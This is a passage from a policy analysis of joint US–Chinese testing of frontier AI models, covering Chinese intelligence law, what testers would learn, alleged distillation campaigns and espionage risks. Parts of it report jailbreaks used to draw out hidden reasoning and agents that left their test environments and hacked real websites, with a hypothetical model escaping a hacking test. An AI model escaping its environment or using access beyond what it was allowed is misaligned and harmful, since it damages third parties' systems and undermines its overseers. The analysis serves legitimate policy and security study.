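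She might also want to tell UK AISI, the British institute coordinating the test. Article 9 of the 2021 rules forbids anyone who finds a flaw from giving undisclosed details of it to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. If her discovery counts as a flaw under the rules, she may tell the American company but not UK AISI, and a test in which one partner cannot describe its most serious finding to the others would not really be joint. A written agreement that the developer will pass findings on to every partner would largely solve this, and the officials running the test should have one in place before it begins.

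The CAC has a much shorter deadline, but it applies to cybersecurity incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes measures under which network operators in China must report larger incidents within four hours. The thresholds in DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) include a leak of personal data on more than a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan. Finding a jailbreak would not meet either threshold. But if the model broke out of the test and damaged a Chinese network badly enough, the affected operator would have to report to the provincial CAC within four hours.

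State security may ask for the prompt at any time, or never. If it does, Articles 7 and 14 of the intelligence law require the researcher to cooperate, and she must not tell the developer about the request.

The result changes if the model uses its hacking ability to find a flaw in someone else's product, such as a router made by a Chinese company. Once the researcher informs the manufacturer, which is clearly a provider, the manufacturer has two days to report the flaw to MIIT. This is how the rules' drafters meant them to work, and the Chinese government receives a foreign model's findings by a lawful and fairly ordinary route. This would happen regularly with American models that can find such flaws, so the partners should decide in advance who reports flaws in third-party products and whether testers in China should see them.

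### How far the duty to cooperate reaches

On a broad reading of the intelligence law, any Chinese citizen can be made to help the intelligence services. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, states that citizens "have a duty to cooperate with state intelligence and security agencies". Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in the online journal *Lawfare* in 2017 that the law went beyond earlier statutes, under which citizens had mostly been asked to help defend against foreign spies, by creating duties that could support offensive intelligence work. On this view, a tester's honesty offers little protection, because an honest citizen would obey the law.

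The narrow reading relies on the words "in accordance with law" in Article 7, which, together with Articles 8 and 19, are supposed to confine the duty to lawful requests that respect people's rights. Article 12 also allows the agencies to form cooperative relationships with individuals and commission work from them, powers that would be less useful if they could conscript everyone. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun made a similar argument for the telecoms company Huawei in a 2018 declaration to the US communications regulator, saying that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant backdoors in its equipment.

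Beijing takes the same position. China's foreign ministry answered Western critics in 2019 by citing Article 8 alongside Article 7. That March, Premier Li Keqiang told reporters that asking companies to spy was not consistent with Chinese law and was not how China behaved. His assurance concerned companies and espionage abroad. Beijing would probably consider neither to be involved when a state employee is asked to report on an official trip, so the assurance is of little help with testers.

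Two legal scholars have shifted the argument from the text of the laws to what the state can do in practice. Donald Clarke of George Washington University, reviewing the Zhong Lun declaration in 2019, objected that it treated Chinese law as an effective limit on the government, when no court could hold the government to that limit. Jeremy Daum, who edits China Law Translate, argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that critics read too much into Article 7, but that repealing it would change little, because the authorities have other means of getting cooperation.

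Clarke and Daum have the stronger argument, but whichever reading of Article 7 is correct, a Western government should assume that the Chinese state can obtain anything a tester from a state institute knows. This doesn't mean that the agencies will question every tester, and most of what a tester learned from a public benchmark would not be worth their time. The duty in Article 7 also covers Chinese citizens employed by American AI companies, and few people propose dismissing them for that reason. But those companies choose and supervise their staff, whereas a tester from Shanghai returns to an employer bound by the same duty.

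The legal objection is therefore weak at levels 1 and 2, where an agency could get little more from the testers than elicitation skills. At levels 4 and 5, the testers' knowledge is itself sensitive, and the statute does not protect it under any interpretation.

### American and British powers

Like China, the United States and Britain can compel companies to help their intelligence services. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, renewed in 2024, lets the government order communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order telecommunications operators to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. Both countries can forbid a recipient to reveal an order. Their agencies also find software flaws and decide for themselves whether to disclose them or keep them for use, under procedures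 both governments have described publicly.

The American and British statutes differ from the Chinese ones in whom they reach and who checks them. They fall mainly on companies that carry or store communications, and they put no general duty on citizens to assist intelligence work. A special court reviews the American programme each year, and a judicial commissioner must approve a British notice. Critics regard these checks as weak, particularly because the American court does not approve individual foreign targets, but a company in either country can challenge an order before an independent court or tribunal, as Apple did in Britain in 2025.

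The difference is smaller for testing than this comparison implies. Nobody has to compel UK AISI or CAISI to share what they learn with other parts of their governments, and the National Security Agency took part in the o1 tests. OpenAI knew it was dealing with the government when it agreed to those tests, and a company that let in testers from CAICT would know the same. A Chinese developer asked to open an unreleased model to CAISI would have reason for a similar worry. The stronger reason to treat Chinese testers differently is that the American and British governments already have authority over the developers and share an interest in protecting them, while China's government has an interest in catching up with them.

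### What a non-disclosure agreement can do

A non-disclosure agreement is still worth having. It can name the individuals who may see results, forbid them to pass anything to Chinese AI companies, prohibit publication, and give the developer a clear right to end the test if somebody breaks the terms. Institutes that want to be invited again have a reason to comply. The agreement also prevents misunderstandings about what is confidential, which may be more common than theft.

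A confidentiality agreement cannot cancel a statutory duty. Commercial agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, and if a developer struck out that exception, the tester could not lawfully keep its promise. The usual safeguard is a clause requiring the recipient to warn the other party before complying, but Article 7 of the intelligence law would probably make that warning illegal. Suing afterwards is also difficult, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars giving foreign courts evidence held in China without approval, and a state institute may claim immunity.

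An agreement between governments could protect test results somewhat better. Under Article 13 of the State Secrets Law, matters that China has promised foreign parties to keep confidential can be state secrets. If Beijing made such a promise about test results and classified them, a tester who passed them to a Chinese developer would be breaking Chinese secrecy law as well as a contract, and could be prosecuted in China. That would deter leaks to industry, and a Western negotiator could reasonably ask for such a promise. But Article 21 lets the head of the institution holding a secret approve access for others whose work requires it, and the intelligence services could easily show that theirs does.

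## Estimating what testers would learn from an unreleased model

No agreement can reliably stop testers' knowledge from reaching the Chinese state, so officials have to estimate how useful that knowledge would be. Its usefulness depends on the testers' level of access and on timing, because much of what they see before a model's release is available to customers a few weeks later.

### What a tester takes away

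The simplest information testers could take away is a set of scores and the date on which the model reached them. A rival government could use a score to judge how good the best American model is at breaking into networks, for example, and a series of dated scores to judge how fast that ability is growing. Developers publish many of these results at release, but a government that sees them earlier has time to prepare. If it learns in May that a model due in June can find flaws in common software, it has a month to repair its own systems or plan how it will use the model.

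Testers also see the model's raw outputs, meaning its answers, code and, for an agent, a log of every step. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often keep that text from customers. Chinese companies appear eager to get it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek prompted Anthropic's Claude model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If a developer shows testers the original reasoning, the testers get what these companies allegedly tried to recreate.

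Knowledge of which safeguards fail loses most of its value if the developer fixes the faults before release, but keeps its value if the developer can't or doesn't fix them.

Elicitation methods can be worth more than any of these results because they carry over to other models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators still use the instruction to measure a model's best performance, and some developers have written it into the standing instructions of their products to improve them.

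Testers may also see the test questions. A question about a weapon can show which step its author considers difficult, and the marking guide gives the right answer. A host government can avoid this by letting each institute bring its own questions, as the British and American institutes did for part of their o1 test. But the American developer could then read the Chinese testers' questions as they arrived. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the test data private, which could eventually help both sides.

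| Level | What the tester gains | How much of it others can get anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | Test designs and scoring rules, plus elicitation methods and hazardous questions if the exchange covers them | Whatever the partners have published |
| 2. Open-weight models | The model's full outputs and reasoning, and the partners' code, logs and elicitation skill | Everything about the model, less of the partners' skill |
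| 3. Released closed models | Scores, outputs and safeguard failures of a product on sale | Nearly all of it |
| 4. Pre-release, safeguards on | The same, some weeks early, and the date on which the model reached its scores | Most of it, after release |
| 5. Pre-release, safeguards off | The model's full ability in hazardous subjects, and the outputs that demonstrate it | Little, unless the safeguards fail in public |

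Level 3 is different for China because an approved account would give a Chinese institute lawful access that it lacks today. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, though determined Chinese users seem to get it through resellers.

### Four risks and how experts rate them

Bucknall and colleagues describe four kinds of technical risk in cooperating with a rival. Cooperation may advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a government may consider dangerous in itself. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular. It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, such as weapons or the weak points of a power grid. It may also give the rival a way to do harm, for instance by misusing shared computers.

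They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers.

| Area of cooperation | Advances capabilities generally | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
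|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification can often be limited to properties that both sides have agreed in advance to check, whereas an evaluation is meant to find out something new. Evaluations get their worst rating for sensitive information because some of them cover hazardous subjects. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone trying to build a model with that ability.

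The ratings count less against joint testing than they may seem to. None is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid cooperating on evaluations. But the ratings are expert judgements from April 2025, which the paper calls preliminary, and a single rating covers everything from a shared benchmark to joint red-teaming. The paper's discussion separates these activities. It finds little opportunity for harm in sharing benchmark methods and more in a joint test that gives a rival access to a model, though Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would be unlikely to exploit that access unnoticed.

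That reassurance applies more to sabotage than to learning. A developer might well notice a tester tampering with its systems, but it cannot detect what the tester remembers. For an unreleased model, the risk of helping the rival in particular therefore deserves a higher rating than it receives for evaluations as a whole. At level 5, so does the risk of exposing sensitive information.

### Distillation and the accusation of September 2026

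The most concrete fear about what a rival could gain is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model (the "teacher") many questions and trains a weaker one (the "student") to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts or write thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that American laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found the practice spreading from research into industry with Beijing's encouragement. According to the review, distillation is not illegal, cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities and does not remove the need for advanced computing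 power.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build their models. The agencies allege that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying data, and used jailbreaks to draw out hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's campaigns allegedly began in late 2024 and targeted four families of American models.

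The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". By this they meant that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, and they did not allege that it directed anyone.

Beijing rejected the accusation within a day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusation as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reported a similar response from the foreign ministry.

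In its reply, the Commerce Ministry mostly defends the practice and says little about whether the six companies did what the agencies described. The two governments had already argued about this privately at talks in Chengdu in July. According to the Reuters review, Chinese officials there defended distillation as standard, said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, and made no firm commitment. It is now hard to doubt that companies in China train on the outputs of American models. The size of the campaigns and who ran them are less certain, because the evidence is account data that American companies and agencies hold and outsiders cannot check. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, cites the campaigns in arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

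All six accused companies are commercial developers, and none is a candidate to supply government testers, although Z.AI grew out of Tsinghua University, a member of CnAISDA. The accusation is therefore not evidence that a Chinese evaluator would pass on test logs, but it does show that China has companies with the skill and motive to use them. A log from a good evaluation contains a difficult task, a complete attempt at it and a score, which is very nearly what a company needs for distillation.

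### How much text a test would produce

For illustration, a large test might give an unreleased model 2,000 tasks and let it try each one ten times, because a single attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do. If the model works as an agent and each of the 20,000 runs takes 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word), the test uses 1 billion tokens. With the same number of attempts and tokens per run, the 40 public hacking challenges that the American institute gave o1 would use only 20 million tokens.

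Developers usually count alleged distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one request and one reply. Anthropic's February post gives figures for three companies. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gives a figure for a fourth, from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. Lawfare cites a smaller figure from Google for an attack on its Gemini model.

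An agent's run includes many exchanges, so comparing 20,000 runs with millions of exchanges makes the test look smaller than it is. If each exchange takes 2,000 tokens, a 50,000-token run has 25 exchanges and the whole test has 500,000. The table gives both comparisons.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | The test as 20,000 runs | The test as 500,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, against Gemini | 100,000 | 20% | 5 times as large |
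| DeepSeek, against Claude | over 150,000 | 13% | 3.3 times as large |
| Moonshot AI, against Claude | over 3.4 million | 0.6% | 15% |
| MiniMax, against Claude | over 13 million | 0.15% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba-linked operators, against Claude | over 28.8 million | 0.07% | 1.7% |

The largest alleged campaign, linked to Alibaba, ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, its operators would have collected as many exchanges as the whole test in about nineteen hours. The comparison in tokens is less precise. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the advisory's figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" for all six companies since late 2024. The total was probably in the tens of billions or higher, because the Alibaba-linked campaign alone would come to about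 29 billion tokens at a modest 1,000 tokens per exchange. A test of 1 billion tokens would therefore probably be a small fraction of the total.

An evaluation would therefore supply far less material than the largest campaigns, but it could supply more than the smallest ones, which Google and Anthropic still considered serious enough to report. Its logs would also be unusually useful, because they would come from a model stronger than any on sale and would already be marked as successes or failures. However, part of each run's 50,000 tokens is text that the model reads, such as files and error messages, and a student model learns less from that.

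A developer also could not tell from the traffic alone whether testers were evaluating the model or collecting training data. Anthropic identifies distillation by very large volumes of requests in a few subjects, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most useful for training. An honest evaluation that attempts each of 2,000 difficult tasks ten times would look much the same.

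The developer can control where the logs go. If it runs the test on its own computers and the visitors leave with only scores and a few agreed extracts, the test is almost useless for distillation. This makes the test less reliable, because the Network's pilot showed that institutes may need to read one another's transcripts to find out why their scores differ. A sensible compromise would be to let the testers read full transcripts on site but take none away.

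### What release would give away anyway

To estimate what early access adds, an official should subtract whatever a customer can obtain after launch. That removes most of level 4, because once the model is on sale, outsiders can measure it, collect its outputs and look for jailbreaks. Chinese companies have allegedly done so on a scale that no testing team could match. The remaining advantage is lead time, the weeks testers have with the model before the public does.

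At level 5, testers would also see how the model behaves without its safeguards. Customers who jailbreak the released product see some of this behaviour, but they see less of it as safeguards improve, so level 5 access becomes more sensitive over time.

Hidden reasoning would also stay private after release, but a developer can withhold it from testers as it does from customers. Testers would then lose some insight into why the model acted as it did.

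The subtraction assumes that the model will be released to the public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic then disabled access to the models worldwide, as Freifeld reported. If Chinese testers had examined these models a month before a planned launch, an advantage expected to last a few weeks would have lasted until access returned. Officials should therefore treat a model as level 5 material, even with its safeguards on, when there is a serious chance that the developer or the government will withhold it.

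A state would also gain different things than a criminal would from access to a model without its safeguards. China has its own weapons scientists, who would probably learn less from a model's advice on pathogens than an amateur would. They would learn how much an American model could help other people, which also matters to China's own defences. Cyberattack is different because an agent that breaks into a realistic copy of a network produces working code that a trained team can use immediately.

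### A few weeks against a gap of months

The value of lead time depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) puts the American lead at about eight months and attributes it to export controls, which it says give American companies roughly ten times as much computing power. Fist, Khan and colleagues are policy analysts who want to extend the lead, and other estimates differ. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China only as "slightly behind".

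If the gap is eight months, four weeks of early access is just over a tenth of it. China could gain at most that much from lead time, and only if its developers turned every day of early access into a day of progress. They would gain less in practice, because they would still need the computing power and time to train their own model. The advantage also wouldn't accumulate, because testers who saw every new American model four weeks early would stay four weeks ahead of the public.

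Some evidence, however, suggests that early access could help Chinese developers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Chinese developers can evidently exploit a new model at once, so they would benefit from a few weeks' head start if logs reached them. Fist and colleagues also cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead by about seven months. The industry wants protection, and Fist and colleagues do not explain how the estimate was made, but if it is even half right, model outputs are very useful to Chinese developers. However, the estimate concerns the effect of many millions of exchanges over a long period, so it does not support expecting a comparable gain from one test whose logs stay with the model's developer.

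The size of the gap also limits how long level 5 findings stay secret. If Chinese models reach a given level of hacking ability about eight months after American ones, Chinese testers will then be able to study that ability at home. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. With early safeguards-off access, a state would mostly learn what the American model can do in the months before then, when the state's defenders have not yet faced those abilities. An attacker would also most want the working code during those months.

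### The reply that China already has the weights

Some supporters of joint testing may answer that none of this matters, because China may already be stealing the weights of American models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said after the US elections of November 2026 that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was doing so, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the American government has. He was arguing for better security at the laboratories and drew no conclusion about testing.

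If the Chinese government already held the model's weights, a visit by its testers would add little beyond the partners' elicitation skill and test questions, because holding the weights gives more access than level 5 does.

But Wiblin offered no evidence for the claim, and the behaviour of Chinese companies counts somewhat against it. Operators linked to Alibaba allegedly ran almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain Claude's answers one at a time. A company that had Claude's weights could have generated those answers itself, without the expense or the risk of exposure. This is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because an intelligence service might steal weights and keep them from companies to protect its source. Even if the state had stolen one laboratory's models, it might not have another's, and might not yet have the version about to go on sale.

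The chance that Beijing has already stolen a model reduces the expected loss from a joint test but doesn't eliminate it. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing already holds a particular model should still count 70% of the loss from showing it to Beijing's testers. To bring that figure near zero, the official would have to be almost certain of the theft, and in that case getting the developer to secure its systems would be more urgent than arranging visits.

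The reply is much stronger when applied to outputs. There is good evidence that Chinese companies already collect the outputs of released American models in enormous quantities, though the exact counts are open to dispute. Refusing to let a Chinese institute test a released model through the ordinary interface would therefore protect almost nothing, as long as the partners kept their methods for eliciting cyberattack and weapons capabilities out of the exercise.

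## Assessing the espionage risk from people and shared systems

Even a joint test of a public model, which would teach neither side much about it, brings people from two rival states into contact, and they may run each other's software. An intelligence service could exploit this by placing its own people among the testers, recruiting staff on the other side, tampering with the shared software, or recording who works on what. American officials and security companies have accused China of using all these methods in other settings, but courts have examined only a small part of the evidence.

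### Testers who report to an intelligence service

Chinese law lets the security agencies question any tester when she returns home. A tester who arrives with instructions poses a different risk, because she would look for information that has little to do with the test, such as which engineers can access a model's weights or which of them are short of money.

In the most relevant recent case, prosecutors say that Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, travelled to the United States between 2022 and 2026 to meet current and former officials at the direction of Chinese intelligence. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* reports that she first told federal agents that a think tank linked to a university in Beijing had sent her, and allegedly admitted later that intelligence officers had. On 1 December 2026 a grand jury indicted her for acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign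 government and for making false statements. She pleaded not guilty. The charges do not cover the alleged intelligence gathering, and the court papers do not specify what information, if any, she passed on.

If the allegations are true, a research post can serve as cover, which matters because CnAISDA's members are mostly universities and research institutes. But Jin arranged private meetings with individuals, and no American institution was hosting her. An official exchange would be less convenient for spying than a tourist visit, because testers would have to give their names, employers and work histories in advance, and the hosts would decide whom they met.

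### Recruiting the other side's staff

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets was committed by an employee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Prosecutors have counted the files in different ways, with totals from more than 500 to more than 1,000. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document about Google's system from the company Ding founded in China: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

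A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September he received a prison sentence of one day less than a year. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026), but sanctions are an executive decision and do not revive the espionage counts. The case therefore proves theft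 for the benefit of Chinese companies, but does not prove that the Chinese state was involved.

The Nvidia affair of November 2026 is better known but much less settled. On 8 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, after *The New York Times* reported on his relationship with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought nearly $5 billion worth of Nvidia technology, according to NPR's *Nvidia launches investigation into CEO's alleged relationship with Chinese spy* (2026). Jensen Huang lost his job within days of his admission.

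The remaining claims are allegations. The *Times* reported that an intelligence memo told the Trump administration that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence* adds that officials thought the aim was to learn about Huang and American AI chips, and possibly to get Nvidia to press for sales of its best chips to China. They did not think he knew. CBS News gives a more cautious version of the American assessment, in which she had contact with a Chinese intelligence officer and may herself have been under Chinese surveillance, but there was no indication that she passed on information of significant value. Nvidia's board said when it opened its inquiry that it had no reason to believe secrets had been compromised, and China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless. The Justice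 Department is investigating. In early December, HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia*, retelling a CNN report, described the inquiry into Alice Huang as preliminary and said it was unclear whether prosecutors would charge her.

The affair suggests that a foreign intelligence service may try to reach an AI company through its customers and social life, but it is poor evidence about testers because the two people involved met through the chip trade.

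Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90% confident that China already had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, called the claim "really irresponsible", according to Antena 3's Romanian report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The same report cites a think tank's finding that 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States come from China. Their origin is not evidence about their loyalty, but it does mean that a Chinese intelligence service already has many people it could approach without any testing programme. Joint testing would add a few more and give recruiters an innocent reason to keep in touch with them.

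### Tampering with shared software

Evaluators routinely run other people's code. The Network's members had to compare programs to find out why their mathematics scores differed, and an attacker who hid functions in such a program would not need to trick anyone into opening it.

Ordinary developer tools can be useful to intruders. The Hacker News' *Chinese TA415 Uses VS Code Remote Tunnels* (2025) describes a campaign in the summer of 2025, which the security company Proofpoint traced to a group that it considers aligned with China. The group sent American specialists on trade with China invitations to a supposed closed briefing, with links to files on public cloud storage. Anyone who opened the files saw a harmless document while a hidden program set up a remote connection through Visual Studio Code, a widely used Microsoft program for writing software. The connection let the intruders read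 files and run commands. A testing team's computers would make and receive such connections all day, so its administrators would have trouble picking out the hostile one.

Government systems are also vulnerable. In 2023, according to Paul Hastings' *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, a China-linked group known as Storm-0558 got into senior American officials' email by abusing the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in to a cloud service. One of the mailboxes belonged to the Commerce Secretary, whose department now houses CAISI. The group did not need a shared platform to do this, but such a platform would store several governments' test material behind one set of logins and would be only as secure as its weakest partner.

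### Mapping who works on what

An intelligence service could use a list of the people who test models for cyberattack ability, with their addresses and specialities, to decide whom to approach and whom to impersonate in messages, even though such a list is not secret in the way that a weapon design is.

The hackers Proofpoint calls TA419 relied on this sort of knowledge. Stan (2026) reports that in February 2026 they posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude (*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July they also posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel. According to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, those who accepted reached a fake Microsoft login window that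 captured their passwords and security codes. One target, Alex Engler, told Reuters that the message felt slightly off, and he uncovered the impostor by asking colleagues (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*).

Fewer than ten people received these approaches. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking as well as technology, and it inferred the link to China from the malware, the servers and the targets. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes an earlier operation in which a Chinese-speaking group also wrote to fewer than ten people, all connected with a single American AI organisation. Attackers who write to so few people have probably identified the important ones beforehand.

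The Network's members sign their papers, so some of the people who do this work are already publicly known. Joint testing would also reveal who does the unpublished work. It would make the hackers' favourite pretext plausible too, because most recipients today would distrust an emailed invitation to collaborate with China on AI testing, but joint testing would make such invitations normal.

### How often official exchange has been the route

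None of these cases involved an official scientific exchange. Ding worked for Google, Alice Huang was a customer, Jin allegedly sought out individuals on private visits, and the hackers wrote to their targets from outside. The older exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, which ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of spying, are a separate and disputed case.

This absence deserves limited weight. China has not taken part in joint government testing of frontier models, so no spy has had the chance to exploit it, and a successful operation would not appear in court records anyway. The cases do show that China's intelligence services, if they are responsible, already have easier ways in that avoid a host government's identity checks. The claim that testers would be used for espionage is therefore plausible but undocumented. An official can reasonably refuse on that basis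 alone where a tester would come near unreleased models or the people who build them, but it is a weak reason to refuse a supervised comparison of Mandarin test results.

### Chinese worries about American intelligence

A security official in Beijing could draw up a similar list. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks. In 2025 the CIA published Mandarin videos inviting Chinese officials to contact it. NSA specialists also helped with the American tests of o1, so a Chinese institute that gave CAISI access to a model could expect some of the visitors, or their advisers, to come from an intelligence agency.

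American companies' defences against espionage add to the suspicion. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The companies are protecting themselves against theft, but a visitor from Shanghai may still conclude that her host used to recruit agents.

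Contact could be more dangerous for a Chinese tester than for her hosts. China's broad definition of espionage covers documents that are not state secrets, and she might have to explain a friendly private dinner when she gets home. A rule that nobody meets a counterpart alone would protect Chinese testers from suspicion and Western testers from recruitment.

### What ordinary protections stop and miss

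| Protection | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before admission | Known officers, military staff, false credentials | People whom a service recruits or pressures later |
| Escorted visits | Wandering, planted devices, private talks on site | What visitors remember, and contact after hours |
| Isolated machines, wiped after use | Malware that spreads, files that leave on a disk | Notes and memory, and the one connection that a closed model still needs |
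| Logging of people and queries | Misuse that stands out, and later denials | Copying that resembles normal work |
| Separate platforms for each side | Hidden functions in the partner's code | Errors that only shared code would reveal |

Ding's case illustrates several of these gaps. By the prosecutors' account, his thefts began three years after Google hired him, so even a perfect check in 2019 would not have found them. The uploads went on for almost a year. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be in the office. The access log presumably recorded the card correctly, even though he was away.

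Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that detects insider threats, says in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that companies verify who someone is and then trust what the person does, which can miss a threat that develops over time. Verification is also weaker for testers from China, because Beijing holds most of the records that a vetter would want to check.

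Escorts work better against visitors than these examples suggest, because guests, unlike employees, cannot move about freely. The same article reports that the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recording device behind a television in a conference room. He is charged only under a federal recording law, and his lawyer called the allegations out of character. A visitor who was never left alone would have found it much harder to leave such a device. OpenAI also tells its staff to wipe whiteboards and to expect approaches from strangers, sometimes romantic ones. A government institute could give every tester this inexpensive training before a joint exercise.

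Separate platforms offer the strongest protection but limit scientific learning the most. If each institute runs only its own software at home and they exchange scores, neither can plant anything in the other's systems, but they may never learn why their scores disagree. A workable middle course is for the institutes to exchange readable source code, inspect it, and run it on a machine that holds nothing else. Inspection can miss a well-hidden flaw, so each institute has to use a machine it could lose without serious harm.

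### Accidents that look like attacks

Joint testing of AI agents also carries a risk that doesn't involve spies, because agents can reach real systems outside their intended environment, as some under development or test did in 2026. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In October investigators with roots in California said they had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

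In the Tencent case, outsiders saw the traffic before they heard the explanation, which rested on the company's own review. Suppose the same thing happened in a US–Chinese hacking test, with an American model escaping and probing a provincial government network in China. The network's defenders would look for the kinds of evidence that Proofpoint used against TA419: the tools, the servers and the targets. They would find working attack code, American addresses and a Chinese government victim. If they then learned that the NSA had advised the American testers, an accident would seem the less likely explanation, and the records that could prove it was one would be on an American company's servers.

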